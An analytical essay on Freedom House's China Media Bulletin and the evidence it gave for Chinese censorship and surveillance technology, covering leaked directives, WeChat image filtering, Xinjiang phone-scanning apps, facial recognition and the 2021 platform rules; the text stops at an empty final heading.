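# Sarah Cook's China Media Bulletin and its record of Chinese censorship and surveillance technology

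## What the China Media Bulletin was and how it gathered its evidence

The China Media Bulletin was Freedom House's email newsletter about censorship, surveillance and propaganda in China. Freedom House, an American nonprofit founded in 1941, monitors and campaigns for civil liberties around the world. Sarah Cook, who has tracked Chinese media and internet controls since 2007, directed the newsletter for much of its run, according to Jeremy Goldkorn in his interview with her, *Beijing's global media influence machine*.

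The first issue of Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin* (2010), dated November 29, 2010, calls itself a "weekly update". The newsletter stayed weekly for about two years. The archive of Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin* lists issue 79 as weekly and issue 80, from early 2013, as biweekly. Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin* (2014) was still biweekly at issue 100. From late 2015, the dates in Freedom House's *Past Issues* are roughly a month apart, with gaps, and the last is January 31, 2025. By 2017 the newsletter was a monthly digest in English and Chinese. The Chinese version was a full edition. Freedom House's *中国媒体快报* (2023), the simplified Chinese text of issue 168, has the same sections as the English.

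### Cook's years in charge

It is unclear when Cook became the bulletin's director. An undated biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, says she "manages the editorial team" of the bulletin. The biography, *Sarah Cook, Senior Research Analyst for East Asia, Freedom House*, dates from soon after her 2013 report on Chinese censorship abroad. She signed *The Long Shadow of Chinese Censorship*, a paper version of that report, as the bulletin's director. She was therefore probably running the bulletin by 2013 or 2014, either as director or as manager of its editorial team.

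Cook most likely stepped down as research director in the first weeks of 2023. Goldkorn introduced her as research director and head of the bulletin when they spoke in November 2022. USCC's *Sarah Cook*, a biography for testimony in March 2023, describes her as a senior advisor who "previously" held that post. Freedom House's *Sarah Cook* lists her as research director "until 2023", and Cook (2024), in *Welcome to UnderReported China*, the opening post of her later newsletter, wrote that she had served "until early last year". She kept writing for the bulletin, including the lead article of the May 2023 issue, *In Beijing's Crackdown on Foreign Firms, Signs of a Much Deeper Problem*. By the January 2024 issue, the lead writer was Yaqiu Wang (2024), with *Watching Taiwan's Free Elections, Chinese Internet Users Lament Their Own Oppression*.

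Before joining Freedom House, Cook co-edited the English translation of a memoir by the Chinese rights lawyer Gao Zhisheng. She also twice attended the UN Human Rights Commission as a delegate for a group working on religious freedom in China. She came to the job as an advocate as well as a researcher, and she never hid that in the bulletin.

### What an issue contained

The April 2018 issue of Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin* is typical. It opens with a picture, in this case of an online memorial for Neihan Duanzi, a humor app that regulators had just closed. Next comes Cook's signed analysis of the growth of surveillance, followed by longer news items, a list of short "censorship updates", and a Hong Kong section. "Beyond China" covers effects abroad, such as a British literary prize's decision that month to relabel a Taiwanese novelist's country after the Chinese embassy complained.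 After that come a profile of a prisoner, a list headed "What to Watch For", and a "Take Action" section with links to circumvention tools and letter-writing campaigns.

Later in 2018, the bulletin added a "Featured Pushback" item about people who had resisted the controls with some success. In the issue led by Cook's *Tech Firms Are Boosting China's Cyber Power*, this item covered the exposure of mass detentions in Xinjiang. The watch list, though placed near the bottom, is important because it contains forecasts that readers can check. In April 2018, for instance, it listed more state media content in several news apps as something to watch for once their suspensions ended.

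### How the controls work

The Great Firewall, the outermost layer of Chinese internet control, blocks foreign websites and services for users in China. It relies on state-run gateways between China's networks and the rest of the world, as Freedom House explains in its 2023 *Freedom on the Net* report. Virtual private networks (VPNs) get around the blocks by sending encrypted traffic to servers outside the country, so regulators pursue VPNs too.

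Censorship inside China's firewall works mostly through media and platforms complying with censorship directives, which are official instructions on what to delete, restrict or promote. *Falling Short* (2008), from the Committee to Protect Journalists, includes testimony from Jimmy Cheng Qinghua, an editor at the state-run China Radio International, who saw thousands of these directives on the station's internal network. They came daily from the Communist Party's Propaganda Department and the government's State Council Information Office.

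Platform companies then carry out much of the censorship. They use keyword filtering, in which software checks posts, messages and searches against blacklists and blocks any that contain a listed word or combination of words. Human moderators handle much of what the software can't. In April 2018 the video app Kuaishou had 2,000 moderators and was trying to hire 3,000 more.

Real-name registration adds a deterrent because it ties an account to a verified identity. From October 1, 2017, users had to register under their real names before commenting on social media or forums. A second set of rules followed a week later and required managers of online groups to police members' posts.

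When North Korean leader Kim Jong-un visited Beijing in late March 2018, the authorities kept the trip secret until he had left. Freedom House reported that the microblogging platform Weibo meanwhile used keyword filtering to block search results for several of his nicknames, including "Kim Fatty III", "Kim Pig" and "the obese patient". The censorship overreached, extending to phrases as vague as "he has arrived" and comments about a "neighbor" or a "visitor from the northeast".

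The filter blocks unrelated posts because it matches characters without regard to what the writer meant. Users who expect a block switch to vaguer wording, so censors who want to keep up have to block that wording too, and each step catches more people who were writing about something else. "He has arrived," for example, could be about a dinner guest. The bulletin's three-sentence item on this doesn't give a count of blocked posts or separate automatic blocking from manual deletion.

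### Where the evidence came from

The bulletin mostly printed other people's reporting. In the first issue, Freedom House listed the sources under each item, and nine of the thirteen items rest on a single source. The sources range from the *New York Times* to *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. They also include the *Epoch Times* and the broadcaster NTDTV, both of which have ties to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government banned in 1999. An item about an Indonesian radio station affiliated with a Falun Gong-related network may well be right, but the evidence for it is thin because NTDTV is the only source.

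The bulletin also drew on others' technical research. Weiboscope, a project at the University of Hong Kong, tracks which Weibo posts disappear. Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin Issue No. 111 January 2016* (2016) included a year-end review based on Weiboscope data, in which a picture of Winnie the Pooh in a toy car topped the list of censored posts for 2015. The picture was a joke about President Xi Jinping at a military parade, and users shared it more than 65,000 times in 70 minutes before censors deleted it. WeChatscope, from the same university, follows public accounts on the messaging app WeChat, and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, tests what Chinese apps block. Former employees of Chinese platforms have also supplied some inside information.

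Freedom House also did its own counting of leaked directives, which came from China Digital Times, a California-based website that collects and translates them. The site's editors check each directive against Chinese media reports to see whether outlets carried it out. They warn that the published wording may be inexact, because officials sometimes give orders by phone or in person, and that the date may be that of the leak rather than the order.

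### The 2014 count of leaked directives

*With a Constant Stream of Media Directives, China's Leaders Micromanage the News* (Cook and Sykes, 2014) was the most substantial original work from the bulletin's early years. Cook and Natalie Sykes, a Freedom House researcher, coded 318 directives from the central authorities by the kind of content they concerned, their subject, and the action they required. China Digital Times had posted the directives between November 2012 and May 2014, the first year and a half of Xi's leadership. One directive could fall under several headings.

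| What the directive concerned or ordered | Number out of 318 |
|---|---|
| News events | 280 |
| Commentary by media outlets | 103 |
| Commentary by users | 34 |
| Government activity or officials | 141 |
| Public health and safety | 51 |
| A "negative" action, such as deletion | 294 |
| A "positive" action as well as a negative one | 101 |
| A positive action only | 24 |
| Use of copy from Xinhua, the state news agency, and no other | 74 |

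About two in five directives called for positive actions, telling editors to publish or promote something, usually the official version, so a good deal of the censorship went beyond deletion. A typical order, from January 2013, required the media to use Xinhua's report on the beating of recruits at a fire department in Inner Mongolia and forbade them to investigate. By contrast, an order from April 2014 called for the deletion of a music video because a kerchief with the words "Free Tibet" appears in it, briefly and upside down.

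Cook and Sykes also found that 56 of the 141 directives on government were about harmless matters such as policy initiatives and official appearances, while 71 were about corruption and other misbehavior. They took this as a sign that officials fear any publicity they can't control, which seems reasonable.

They also inferred, less convincingly, that controlling news was apparently a higher priority for the party than controlling commentary of any kind, because so few directives concerned users' comments. But directives are largely instructions to newsrooms and news sites, so one would expect them to be about news. A platform with a blacklist and moderators can delete users' posts without a new order for each topic. A 2013 Harvard study of Weibo deletions, which they cite, found that censors concentrated on posts that tended toward collective action. The two results are compatible if they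 describe different parts of the system.

The analysis fed into a longer Freedom House study, *The Politburo's Predicament*, and Freedom House repeated the exercise each year. Cook found that health and safety was the largest category in 2015, with 21 of 75 negative directives, and that the economy had risen from seventh place to second in a year of stock market trouble. Rankings from different reports are not always directly comparable. In 2014 Cook and Sykes called health and safety the second most frequent subject, but the 2016 comparison ranked it third in the same sample. This is probably because Cook now counted official wrongdoing and innocuous government activity separately, and at 71 and 56 both rank ahead of health and safety at 51.

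### How far the method can be trusted

Leaks are also not a random sample, because someone has to decide that an order is worth the risk of passing on. Cook acknowledged this in the January 2018 issue of Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin*, citing Samuel Wade of China Digital Times, who noted that the topics that turn up most often may reflect what whistleblowers care about rather than what the party fears. Orders about media and censorship may well be overrepresented, since leakers often work in the media.

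The sample was also small and shrinking. One order from the Central Propaganda Department in September 2015 was numbered 320 for that year, while Freedom House later counted 81 leaked directives from all of 2015. If the numbering was consecutive, the archive held at most about a quarter of what the authorities sent out, and probably a lot less. Leaks fell from a combined 341 in 2013 and 2014 to 43 in 2017. Xiao Qiang, the founder of China Digital Times, thought that officials were issuing as many orders as before but that sharing them had become much more dangerous. With only 43 documents, a difference of five or six between categories means little.

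The leaks can support a claim about a particular order, especially where other evidence agrees with it. Weiboscope recorded spikes in deletions in 2017 that lined up with specific directives, including those on the death of the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo. Freedom House noted that in September 2018 the *New York Times* separately obtained directives on economic news. So there is good reason to believe that the system exists and works roughly as the leaked documents suggest, but the percentages deserve much less weight.

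Summaries of other people's work can lose the original caveats. In a small example from the April 2018 issue, the caption under the opening picture gives Neihan Duanzi as many as 200 million users at its height, without attribution. The article itself attributes that number to the platform and adds that news sources put the figure at 4 million just before the closure.

Critics have mostly focused on Freedom House as an organization. US government grants have long paid for much of its work, and in 2025 its website carried a notice about how the American foreign aid freeze affected its operations. Cook (2020) acknowledged support for a report on Chinese media influence from the International Republican Institute, which also relies heavily on US government money. Political scientists have argued for years over whether Freedom House's country scores favor American allies. In December 2019 China's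 foreign ministry announced sanctions on Freedom House and four other American organizations, accusing them of inciting violence in Hong Kong's protests, and in 2020 it sanctioned Freedom House's president.

Beijing's accusation was about Hong Kong, not the bulletin's reporting on censorship. The funding is a better objection, because it gives a reason to expect a slant in what the editors covered and what Cook recommended. But it is a poor reason to doubt that Weibo blocked a search for "Kim Pig", which anyone with a Weibo account could have tested at the time. The editors also included some news that didn't fit such a slant. In the same April 2018 issue, they reported that Weibo announced a ban on gay content and dropped it three days into the campaign after an outcry from users, and that the party's own *People's Daily* published a commentary against discrimination.

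## 2017 to 2019: image filters, facial recognition and police access to WeChat

Keyword filters don't work on images, so for years Chinese users got around them by posting cartoons and pictures of text. From late 2017, Cook and her colleagues wrote more and more about software that recognizes pictures, voices, faces and behavior. The November 2017 issue of Freedom House's newsletter reported that the company iFlytek was building a national database of voice samples for the police, including samples from people who weren't suspected of a crime. Another item describes police at gas stations in Xinjiang, the western region where most of China's Uyghurs live, comparing people's faces with their identity cards.

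Control of pictures was still crude. Around the Communist Party congress in October 2017, WeChat stopped users from changing their profile pictures, names and taglines, where they often made political comments, citing "system maintenance". WeChat's owner, Tencent, froze names and profile pictures again during a regional summit in June 2018.

### How WeChat filtered pictures

By then WeChat also had two automatic filters for pictures. Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This* (2018) explains how they worked on Moments, a feed that only a user's approved contacts can see. The researchers posted pictures from an account registered abroad and checked after 60 seconds whether an account registered to a mainland Chinese phone number could see them. WeChat hid censored pictures only from mainland accounts. The person who posted one got no notice and still saw it in their own feed. The researchers then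 altered censored pictures slightly, because any change that got a picture through was a clue to what the software measured.

One filter reads text inside pictures, using optical character recognition (OCR). It works roughly like this:

1. The software converts the picture to shades of gray. The brightness of each point is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue.
2. It groups separate shapes into characters, since a single Chinese character can have several unconnected parts.
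3. It identifies the characters.
4. It applies keyword filtering to the text.

This usually took between 5 and 30 seconds, during which other users could see the picture.

To test the gray conversion, the researchers put colored text on a gray background that the formula rates as equally bright. A person can read such text easily, but it vanishes when the software removes the color. All 150 of these pictures got past the filter. The researchers also drew characters out of small squares or letters, so that each character broke into many fragments. Of these pictures, 23 of the 25 with squares and all 25 with letters got past the filter.

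WeChat's blacklist for pictures differed from its blacklist for text messages. Of 876 keyword combinations blocked in group chats, 309 also triggered the picture filter. One of the 309 combined "internet freedom", "globally", "report" and "the worst", an apparent reference to Freedom House's own ranking of China.

WeChat's other filter compared each upload with a list of banned pictures and usually acted within 10 seconds. The software appeared to resize the picture based on its shorter side, convert it to gray, and reduce it to a "fingerprint" to compare with those of banned pictures. Citizen Lab couldn't establish exactly how it calculated the fingerprint, though the edges of shapes clearly mattered.

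The researchers tried several changes on 15 banned pictures. Reversing the colors got only four past the filter, but flipping the pictures left to right or turning them on their side got all 15 through. A flipped photograph of the dissident Liu Xiaobo still obviously shows him, and software trained to recognize him would probably have caught it. The researchers concluded that the filter was matching known pictures and had no general ability to judge what a picture was about.

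In the September 2018 issue, Freedom House wrote in a caption that WeChat had censored a picture of Xi Jinping "via blacklist and artificial intelligence". That is fair for the text filter, since OCR usually depends on machine learning. But readers could easily have concluded that WeChat's software could recognize political satire, and Citizen Lab's tests suggest it couldn't. Cook also wrote that the filters could close the loophole that pictures had offered. They did close it for anyone who posted a banned picture unchanged. People who knew how to alter a picture could easily get around the filters, but most users wouldn't have known they needed to, because WeChat never told them the picture had disappeared.

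A year later, Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This 2* (2019) covered chats as well. WeChat generally filtered Moments and group chats more heavily than one-to-one chats, as one would expect if the main aim was to stop pictures from spreading. Many of the 220 blocked pictures the researchers collected concerned news events, such as the arrest of Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou.

### Phone scanning in Xinjiang

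Cook's April 2018 essay for Freedom House, "China's Ever-Expanding Surveillance State", begins with Xinjiang. She called the region an incubator where the authorities tested methods on Uyghurs and Kazakhs before using them elsewhere. Residents already lived among cameras, checkpoints and informants, and some hotels in Urumqi, the regional capital, were using facial recognition to check visitors' identity cards.

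Her main technical example was Jingwang ("Clean Net"), an Android app that the authorities ordered residents to install in July 2017. Police enforced the order by checking phones on the street, according to Radio Free Asia's *Uyghurs in China Forced to Install Surveillance App*. The Open Technology Fund, a US-funded program that supports tools for internet freedom, had researchers reverse-engineer the app to find out what data it collected, where it sent the data and how securely.

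The app calculates an identifier for each file on the phone and compares it with a list of files that the authorities consider dangerous. If it finds a match, it tells the user to delete the file. It also sends information about every file to an outside server without encryption, so others could intercept it.

Cook quoted the fund's statement that users would have "every file stored on their device sent to an unknown entity". BuzzFeed News' *China Is Forcing People To Download An App* also quotes that line, but describes the findings more narrowly, saying that the app sent information about every file. With a list of identifiers, the police can check whether someone has a known recording of a sermon, but they can't see the person's family photographs. The narrower version is probably right, since it fits how the app searches for matches.

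Human Rights Watch's later report *China: Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* analyzed a police database that apparently contained nine months of results from the Jingwang app in 2017 and 2018. The app had run nearly 11 million searches on 1.2 million phones and found matches on about 1,400, or roughly one phone in 860. Of the about 1,000 different files it matched, 57 percent were common religious material, including readings of the Quran, so Cook was right that the app targeted ordinary religious life.

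The May 2019 issue of Freedom House's bulletin covers a second app, which Xinjiang police used to record details such as a person's blood type, political affiliation, and whether their phone contained WhatsApp or a VPN. The app sent this information to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that combines data about residents and flags people for investigation. The system sorted people into 36 suspicious types, including those who had stopped using a smartphone or who used "an abnormal amount of electricity". It then produced lists of people for officials to consider for detention.

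Cure53, a security firm, audited the police app's source code in late 2018 at the request of Human Rights Watch. The code shows what officers had to record and which behavior counted as suspicious, but not how often flagging someone led to their detention.

### Faces, gaits and an open database

In the April 2018 essay, Cook also singled out SenseTime, a facial-recognition company founded in Hong Kong. Businesses used its software for payments and logins. Citing the news site Quartz, she reported that its clients also included police in places such as Guangdong and Yunnan provinces and at least one prison in Inner Mongolia. She also described how police at a concert in Nanchang caught a man suspected of "economic crimes" in a crowd of 60,000. The *Washington Post* had credited facial recognition with the arrest, but Cook didn't identify the supplier, so the technology may not have been SenseTime's.

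By April 2019, facial recognition software in China was picking out Uyghurs from the Han majority, whether or not they were suspects, according to a *New York Times* investigation relayed by Freedom House. One developer, CloudWalk, advertised that its product could alert police if the number of Uyghurs in a neighborhood rose unexpectedly. In Sanmenxia, a city in central China far from Xinjiang, police ran half a million face scans in one month to test such a system.

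Two items in the March 2019 issue of Freedom House's bulletin should be read with more caution. One is about Watrix, a start-up whose software identifies people by their walk. Watrix claimed that the software was more than 96 percent accurate and worked from up to 50 meters away, and police in Beijing, Shanghai and Chongqing were testing it. The bulletin correctly attributes the accuracy figure to the company but doesn't explain what Watrix measured. If it meant four mistakes for every 100 people, scanning the Nanchang crowd of 60,000 would have produced 2,400 mistakes.

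SenseNets is a company in Shenzhen that sells facial recognition and crowd analysis. In February 2019 Victor Gevers, a Dutch security researcher, found that one of its databases had been open to anyone on the internet since July 2018. It held records on 2.6 million people in Xinjiang, including their identity numbers, addresses, ethnicities, employers and locations over the previous 24 hours. SenseNets locked the database after Gevers reported it. The leak is good evidence that a private company held detailed tracking data on a large population. It is reasonable to infer that the police were using the data, given what was happening in Xinjiang, but the leak as reported doesn't establish who had access or what they did with it.

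### Did police work make the companies' products better?

Cook ended the April essay by predicting that police demand, and the data that came with it, would improve the companies' algorithms and make their products more attractive to foreign autocrats. In September 2018 she added that developers could fix errors related to race by using a mixture of Han, Uyghur and African faces, with the African faces coming from a new deal with Zimbabwe's government. She gave no evidence at the time that any of this had happened.

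Four years later, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested something close to her claim. The three economists identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and matched them with government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and with official registrations of new software. They called a police contract "data-rich" if the local area had an above-median number of high-resolution cameras per resident, and "data-scarce" otherwise. Then they compared how firms' output changed after their first police contract:

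y(i,t) = Σ β₁(T) · T(i,t) · Data(i) + Σ β₂(T) · T(i,t) + α(t) + γ(i) + ε(i,t)

Here y is the total number of commercial products that firm i had released by half-year t. T marks the number of half-years before or after the contract, and Data is 1 for a data-rich contract and 0 otherwise. α removes differences between periods, γ removes fixed differences between firms, and ε is the error. The important number is β₁, the extra output that followed a data-rich contract.

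After three years β₁ was about 1.9 products, an increase of 20.2 percent on the level before the contract. Firms with data-rich contracts also released 2.9 more products for government use. The two groups' trends had not differed significantly before the contracts, which makes it less likely that data-rich contracts went to firms already increasing their output faster. The result also held when Beraja and colleagues left out Beijing and Shanghai, and when they controlled for local income and contract value.

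This is fairly strong support for Cook's general point. The main weakness is that the economists never saw what data a firm received and inferred it from the number of cameras. The effect also varied over time, from 1.0 product after one year to 0.5 after eighteen months and 1.9 after three years. A count of new products doesn't measure whether the software became more accurate, so Cook's suggestion about race-related errors remains untested.

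A companion study by the same economists found that firms that sold facial recognition to Chinese police later did better at exporting software, according to IEEE Spectrum's *China’s AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*. The economists suggested that access to data might be the reason.

### What compliance cost the companies

Cook's September 2018 essay for Freedom House, "Tech Firms Are Boosting China's Cyber Power", is mostly about how the companies carried out the state's censorship and surveillance while also suffering from it.

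Her best example was Jinri Toutiao, a news app with an estimated 120 million users. On April 9, 2018, it and three competitors disappeared from Android app stores in China, apparently as punishment for "inappropriate" videos. Toutiao's suspension lasted three weeks. Two days after it began, Zhang Yiming, chief executive of Toutiao's parent company ByteDance, apologized for content out of line with "socialist core values". The company increased its content monitors from 6,000 to 10,000, and in May it added spreading "correct public opinion orientation" to its mission statement. This broadly fits the bulletin's forecast that the suspended apps would carry more state media content, although Cook gave no figures for how much they carried afterward.

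Cook named two other problems for companies. The first was unpredictable regulators. In July 2018 Facebook seemed to have permission to open a subsidiary in Zhejiang Province, but the announcement disappeared within hours. The second was distrust abroad of companies close to the Chinese state, as when Australia barred Huawei and ZTE from its 5G network.

The rules cost the companies money, but Cook didn't compare the costs with their revenue, so it's hard to tell how much they mattered. Some businesses profited from the rules. In April 2019 Freedom House noted that the website of the party newspaper *People's Daily* was selling its censorship expertise to other companies. One of its customers was Toutiao.

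### How far police could see into WeChat

On April 10, 2018, an internet police department in Hangzhou ordered an investigation of someone who had criticized Xi Jinping in an eight-member WeChat group. The person had used a pseudonym, but the leaked order, which China Digital Times published, gave their real name, address and phone number. Cook cited it in her April essay for Freedom House as a sign of how thoroughly the police had penetrated apps like WeChat.

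The case is evidence that a pseudonym offered little protection under real-name registration. But Cook does not explain how the police came to see the message. Software might have flagged it, or one of the other seven people might have reported it. She also mentions a legal complaint by Huang Qi, a detained activist, who said that Tencent had given his private messages to police. If he was right, the company handed over data in at least some investigations, but that does not show that police were watching everyone's chats all the time.

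New rules that took effect on November 1, 2018 allowed police to enter the premises of any internet service company, from mobile providers to internet cafés, and copy data they considered relevant to cybersecurity. Police could also remotely inspect a company's network for weaknesses if they gave notice. Freedom House pointed out that the Ministry of Public Security had left "relevance" vague, and that the rules gave a legal basis to what police were already doing.

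In March 2019, Gevers found an unprotected collection of more than 300 million private messages. The news item in that month's issue of Freedom House's bulletin mentions only the messages and the personal details attached to them. In her lead essay for the same issue, Cook also wrote that conversations on Tencent's apps among users at internet cafés "are being relayed" to police stations across China, with the users' identities. She attributed this to Gevers, and it may well be correct, but the collection is direct evidence only that somebody gathered the messages. It doesn't establish whether police read them, or whether they came from Tencent or another source, such as monitoring software on the cafés' computers.

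Gevers made a larger claim in April, which Freedom House reported the following month. He said that words such as "Tibet", "1989" and "Xi Jinping" caused WeChat to capture the whole conversation for review, and that on March 18 alone this caught 3.6 billion messages in Chinese and 59 million in English. About 19 million of the English messages came from users around the globe. Human reviewers can't have read more than a small fraction of the total. Even 10,000 reviewers, the size of Toutiao's enlarged staff, would each have had 360,000 Chinese messages to read from that day. If the numbers are right, most of the messages must have been stored or sorted further by software. The finding about foreign users matters more, because Citizen Lab had found that picture censorship applied only to accounts with mainland numbers, but it rested on one researcher's reading of exposed data.

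### The case for leaving Tencent

Cook's March 2019 essay, "Worried about Huawei? Take a Closer Look at Tencent", included the café messages in a wider case against Tencent. WeChat had closed thousands of independent accounts, and users had gone to prison for comments they thought were private. WeChat had also censored politics abroad, deleting a message to constituents in which a Canadian member of parliament praised Hong Kong's protesters. Cook advised people outside China to ask whether they really needed WeChat, governments to restrict its use by their staff, and investors, including pension funds, to sell their Tencent shares.

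She didn't expect this to reform Tencent, whose "very survival" depended on obeying the party. She wanted to limit the damage and stop outsiders from supporting it. That moral argument is coherent whether or not Tencent was a willing partner. Her financial argument, that the shares had fallen 19 percent in a year and would probably fall further, was much weaker, because a fall in one year doesn't reliably predict a fall in the next.

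There was some evidence that investors could influence other companies. In April 2019 SenseTime sold its 51 percent stake in Tangli Technologies, a venture building surveillance systems aimed at Uyghurs. The *Financial Times* reported that SenseTime was worried about putting off foreign investors before a stock market listing. Tangli's systems remained after the sale.

### Databases of "key individuals"

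In October 2019 Cook wrote about the police again, in an essay for Freedom House with Emile Dirks, a doctoral candidate in Toronto. The essay is about "key individuals", the people whom Chinese police list for special monitoring. Guidelines from 2007 define them as anyone "suspected of threatening national security or public order". In practice, local police also listed petitioners, people with mental illnesses, Falun Gong practitioners and foreigners.

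These databases followed the model of the Dynamic Control System, which dates from 2006 and held records on more than two million registered drug users. When someone on the list used their national identity number, for instance to buy a train ticket, the system alerted the police. Officers could then find the person, make them take a urine test, and add the result to their file.

Companies later sold similar products for other groups. A 2008 system from Hongda Software recorded who had introduced a Falun Gong practitioner to the movement and how devoted the practitioner was. Yidiantong offered fields for bank accounts, social media and petitioners' complaints. It said its database exchanged data in real time with hotels, internet cafés, airports and railway stations. Some companies added handheld devices. In Yunnan in 2017, an officer typed a foreign student's name into one and immediately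 saw his passport number and hotel address.

These findings suggest that police methods traveled into Xinjiang as well as out of it, which complicates Cook's earlier description of the region as an incubator. Police elsewhere had been tracking listed people for about a decade before the mass detentions in Xinjiang, and the questions about Falun Gong practitioners look like forerunners of the later ratings of Uyghurs as "safe", "average" or "unsafe".

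Dirks and Cook relied on more than 70 local government notices from 26 of China's 34 provinces and regions, 13 police tenders, and companies' manuals and screenshots. These sources are good evidence of what police wanted and what companies offered, but weaker evidence of how well the systems worked, because Dirks and Cook couldn't examine the products and the claims about real-time links came from sellers. They estimated that tens of millions of people were affected but didn't explain the estimate. A watch list later leaked from Shanghai gave a closer look at whom the police had listed.

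## 2020 to 2022: stricter rules for platforms and leaks from police databases

In China, internet companies are liable for what their users post. Regulators can fine a company that lets banned content through or revoke its license, as Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion II* (2020) explains, so officials don't need to send an order about every topic. Companies have good reason to delete too much, because missing a banned post usually hurts them more than removing a harmless one. From 2020 to 2022, Cook and her colleagues followed new rules that added to these duties.

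### Which words the pandemic filters blocked

On December 31, 2019, Wuhan's health commission issued its first public notice about a new pneumonia. Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion* (2020) reported that the live-streaming app YY began blocking terms about the illness the same day. YY keeps its blacklist inside the app, where researchers can read it, and they saw 45 new terms appear. WeChat's blacklist was harder to access, so the researchers sent keywords from news coverage in messages between one account with a mainland Chinese number and two with Canadian numbers, according to BuzzFeed News' *China's Biggest Messaging App Has Been Censoring Coronavirus Content Since January*.

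Between January 18 and May 14, 2020, they found 2,174 blocked keywords on WeChat. Many were combinations of several words.

| Blocked term | App | Date found | What it referred to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown Wuhan pneumonia | YY | December 31, 2019 | The outbreak |
| Someone + himself | WeChat | February 3, 2020 | Xi's statement that he was "personally" directing the response |
| Since January 3 + notified US 30 times + epidemic information | WeChat | February 5, 2020 | A foreign ministry briefing |
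| Coronavirus + human-to-human + Li Wenliang | WeChat | February 9, 2020 | A Wuhan doctor whom the authorities reprimanded for warning colleagues, and who died of the disease |
| Trump + test + infection + government + virus | WeChat | May 13, 2020 | American politics |

The third example is the most surprising because it repeats the government's own words. On February 3, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China had notified the United States 30 times since January 3. The statement presumably became awkward because health officials hadn't told the Chinese public until January 20 that the virus spread between people.

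The dates show when the researchers found each block, which may have begun earlier. The bulletin's October 2020 issue, Freedom House's *Xi legitimacy crisis, 100 days of Hong Kong law* (2020), added in an item on the study that the blocking affected "tens of millions of posts and conversations". Tests like these can't support that number because they show whether a term is blocked, not how many people tried to send it. Citizen Lab also couldn't tell how many of the blocks followed a government order.

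Freedom House's *Coronavirus-era repression, propaganda, censorship, surveillance and more* (2020), the bulletin's March 2020 issue, describes a few weeks from January 19 when censors seemed to allow fairly open discussion and Chinese journalists used the time to investigate the outbreak. This ended after the party's Politburo met on February 3. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, accused public WeChat accounts of illegal reporting and put Weibo and Tencent under "special supervision". WeChat then suspended many personal accounts, which also cut people off from its payment service.

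Censors had acted similarly after the Sichuan earthquake in 2008 and a high-speed train crash in 2011. But January was probably less open than the bulletin suggested. The March issue says WeChat's blocking began in early February, while BuzzFeed News, reporting on the same research, said it went back to at least January 1.

### The new rules of early 2021

In 2020, regulators suspended Weibo's list of trending topics for a week in June and the comment functions of NetEase, another large internet company, for a week in October, according to Freedom House's *2021 Censorship Predictions, Facial Recognition Pushback, Hong Kong Media Arrests* (2020). Both penalties were milder than Toutiao's three-week suspension in 2018.

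Angeli Datt, a research analyst at Freedom House, and Cook surveyed the new rules in the April 2021 issue, *Retooling censorship, Xinjiang cotton, Hong Kong press freedom* (Freedom House, 2021). Some were speech codes for people the party already controlled fairly tightly. The party's Central Committee barred officials from publicly criticizing its decisions. The press regulator began checking journalists' personal social media posts, as far back as December 2019, before renewing their press cards. An association under the culture ministry issued 15 rules for performers, including a duty to promote "the party's line", and could ban offenders from the industry for life.

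In March 2021 the authorities reportedly ordered the e-commerce company Alibaba to sell its media holdings, including its 30 percent stake in Weibo. A year earlier, the CAC had rebuked Weibo for censoring news of an Alibaba executive's affair with an online celebrity, because that censorship served a shareholder and not the party.

LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, had agreed to censor content when it expanded into China in 2014, and it had 52 million users there. The CAC reportedly found that it had censored too little during the annual legislative session in March 2021, and ordered it to stop accepting new users for 30 days. That October, LinkedIn announced it would shut down its service in China. Freedom House's *Beijing's Global Content Manipulation, Plenum Propaganda, Sports Activism* (2021) linked this and other departures to new data rules, but the earlier dispute suggests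 that censorship demands may have mattered too.

The rules with the widest reach covered self-media, independently run accounts that publish news or commentary. From February 22, 2021, these accounts needed a permit to publish news and had to register under real names. The rules also banned "using emergencies to incite extreme emotions". Platforms had to manage accreditation, rate accounts and suspend offenders. WeChat, Baidu and Sohu were already warning users not to comment on news without accreditation before the rules took effect, according to the February issue, Freedom House's *China's information isolation, new censorship rules, transnational repression* (2021).

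Two drafts would have updated older rules. One would have revised the internet services regulations of 2000 and added "false information" and material that "incites illegal assemblies" to the list of banned content. Freedom House pointed out that this draft mostly wrote existing practice into law. The other, a radio and television law, would have extended broadcasting rules from 1997 to video-sharing sites and internet television.

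### Why then?

Datt and Cook proposed three causes: Xi's personal involvement, the political damage from the pandemic, and the party's fear of competition for control of information.

The CAC gave "false information" about the pandemic as a reason for the self-media rules. The pandemic's link to the code for party officials is more of an inference. Prominent party members had criticized Xi's handling of the outbreak, and in September 2020 a court sentenced one of them, the property tycoon Ren Zhiqiang, to 18 years in prison. The leadership plausibly wanted to discourage others.

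Xi also clearly played a part in the pressure on technology companies, since he chaired a meeting in March 2021 that called for better laws on platforms. Datt and Cook saw his "stylistic fingerprints" on the two drafts, but that is weaker evidence, because internet rules from 2000 would have needed an update under any leader.

As for competition, a senior propaganda official, Xu Lin, came close to stating that motive in November 2020 when he warned of "capital manipulating public opinion". In October 2021 regulators proposed banning private investment in news media. But Alibaba's media power probably explains only part of its troubles. Its cofounder Jack Ma had publicly attacked China's financial regulators in October 2020, and officials were also drafting rules against monopolies in e-commerce.

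### How the four forecasts turned out

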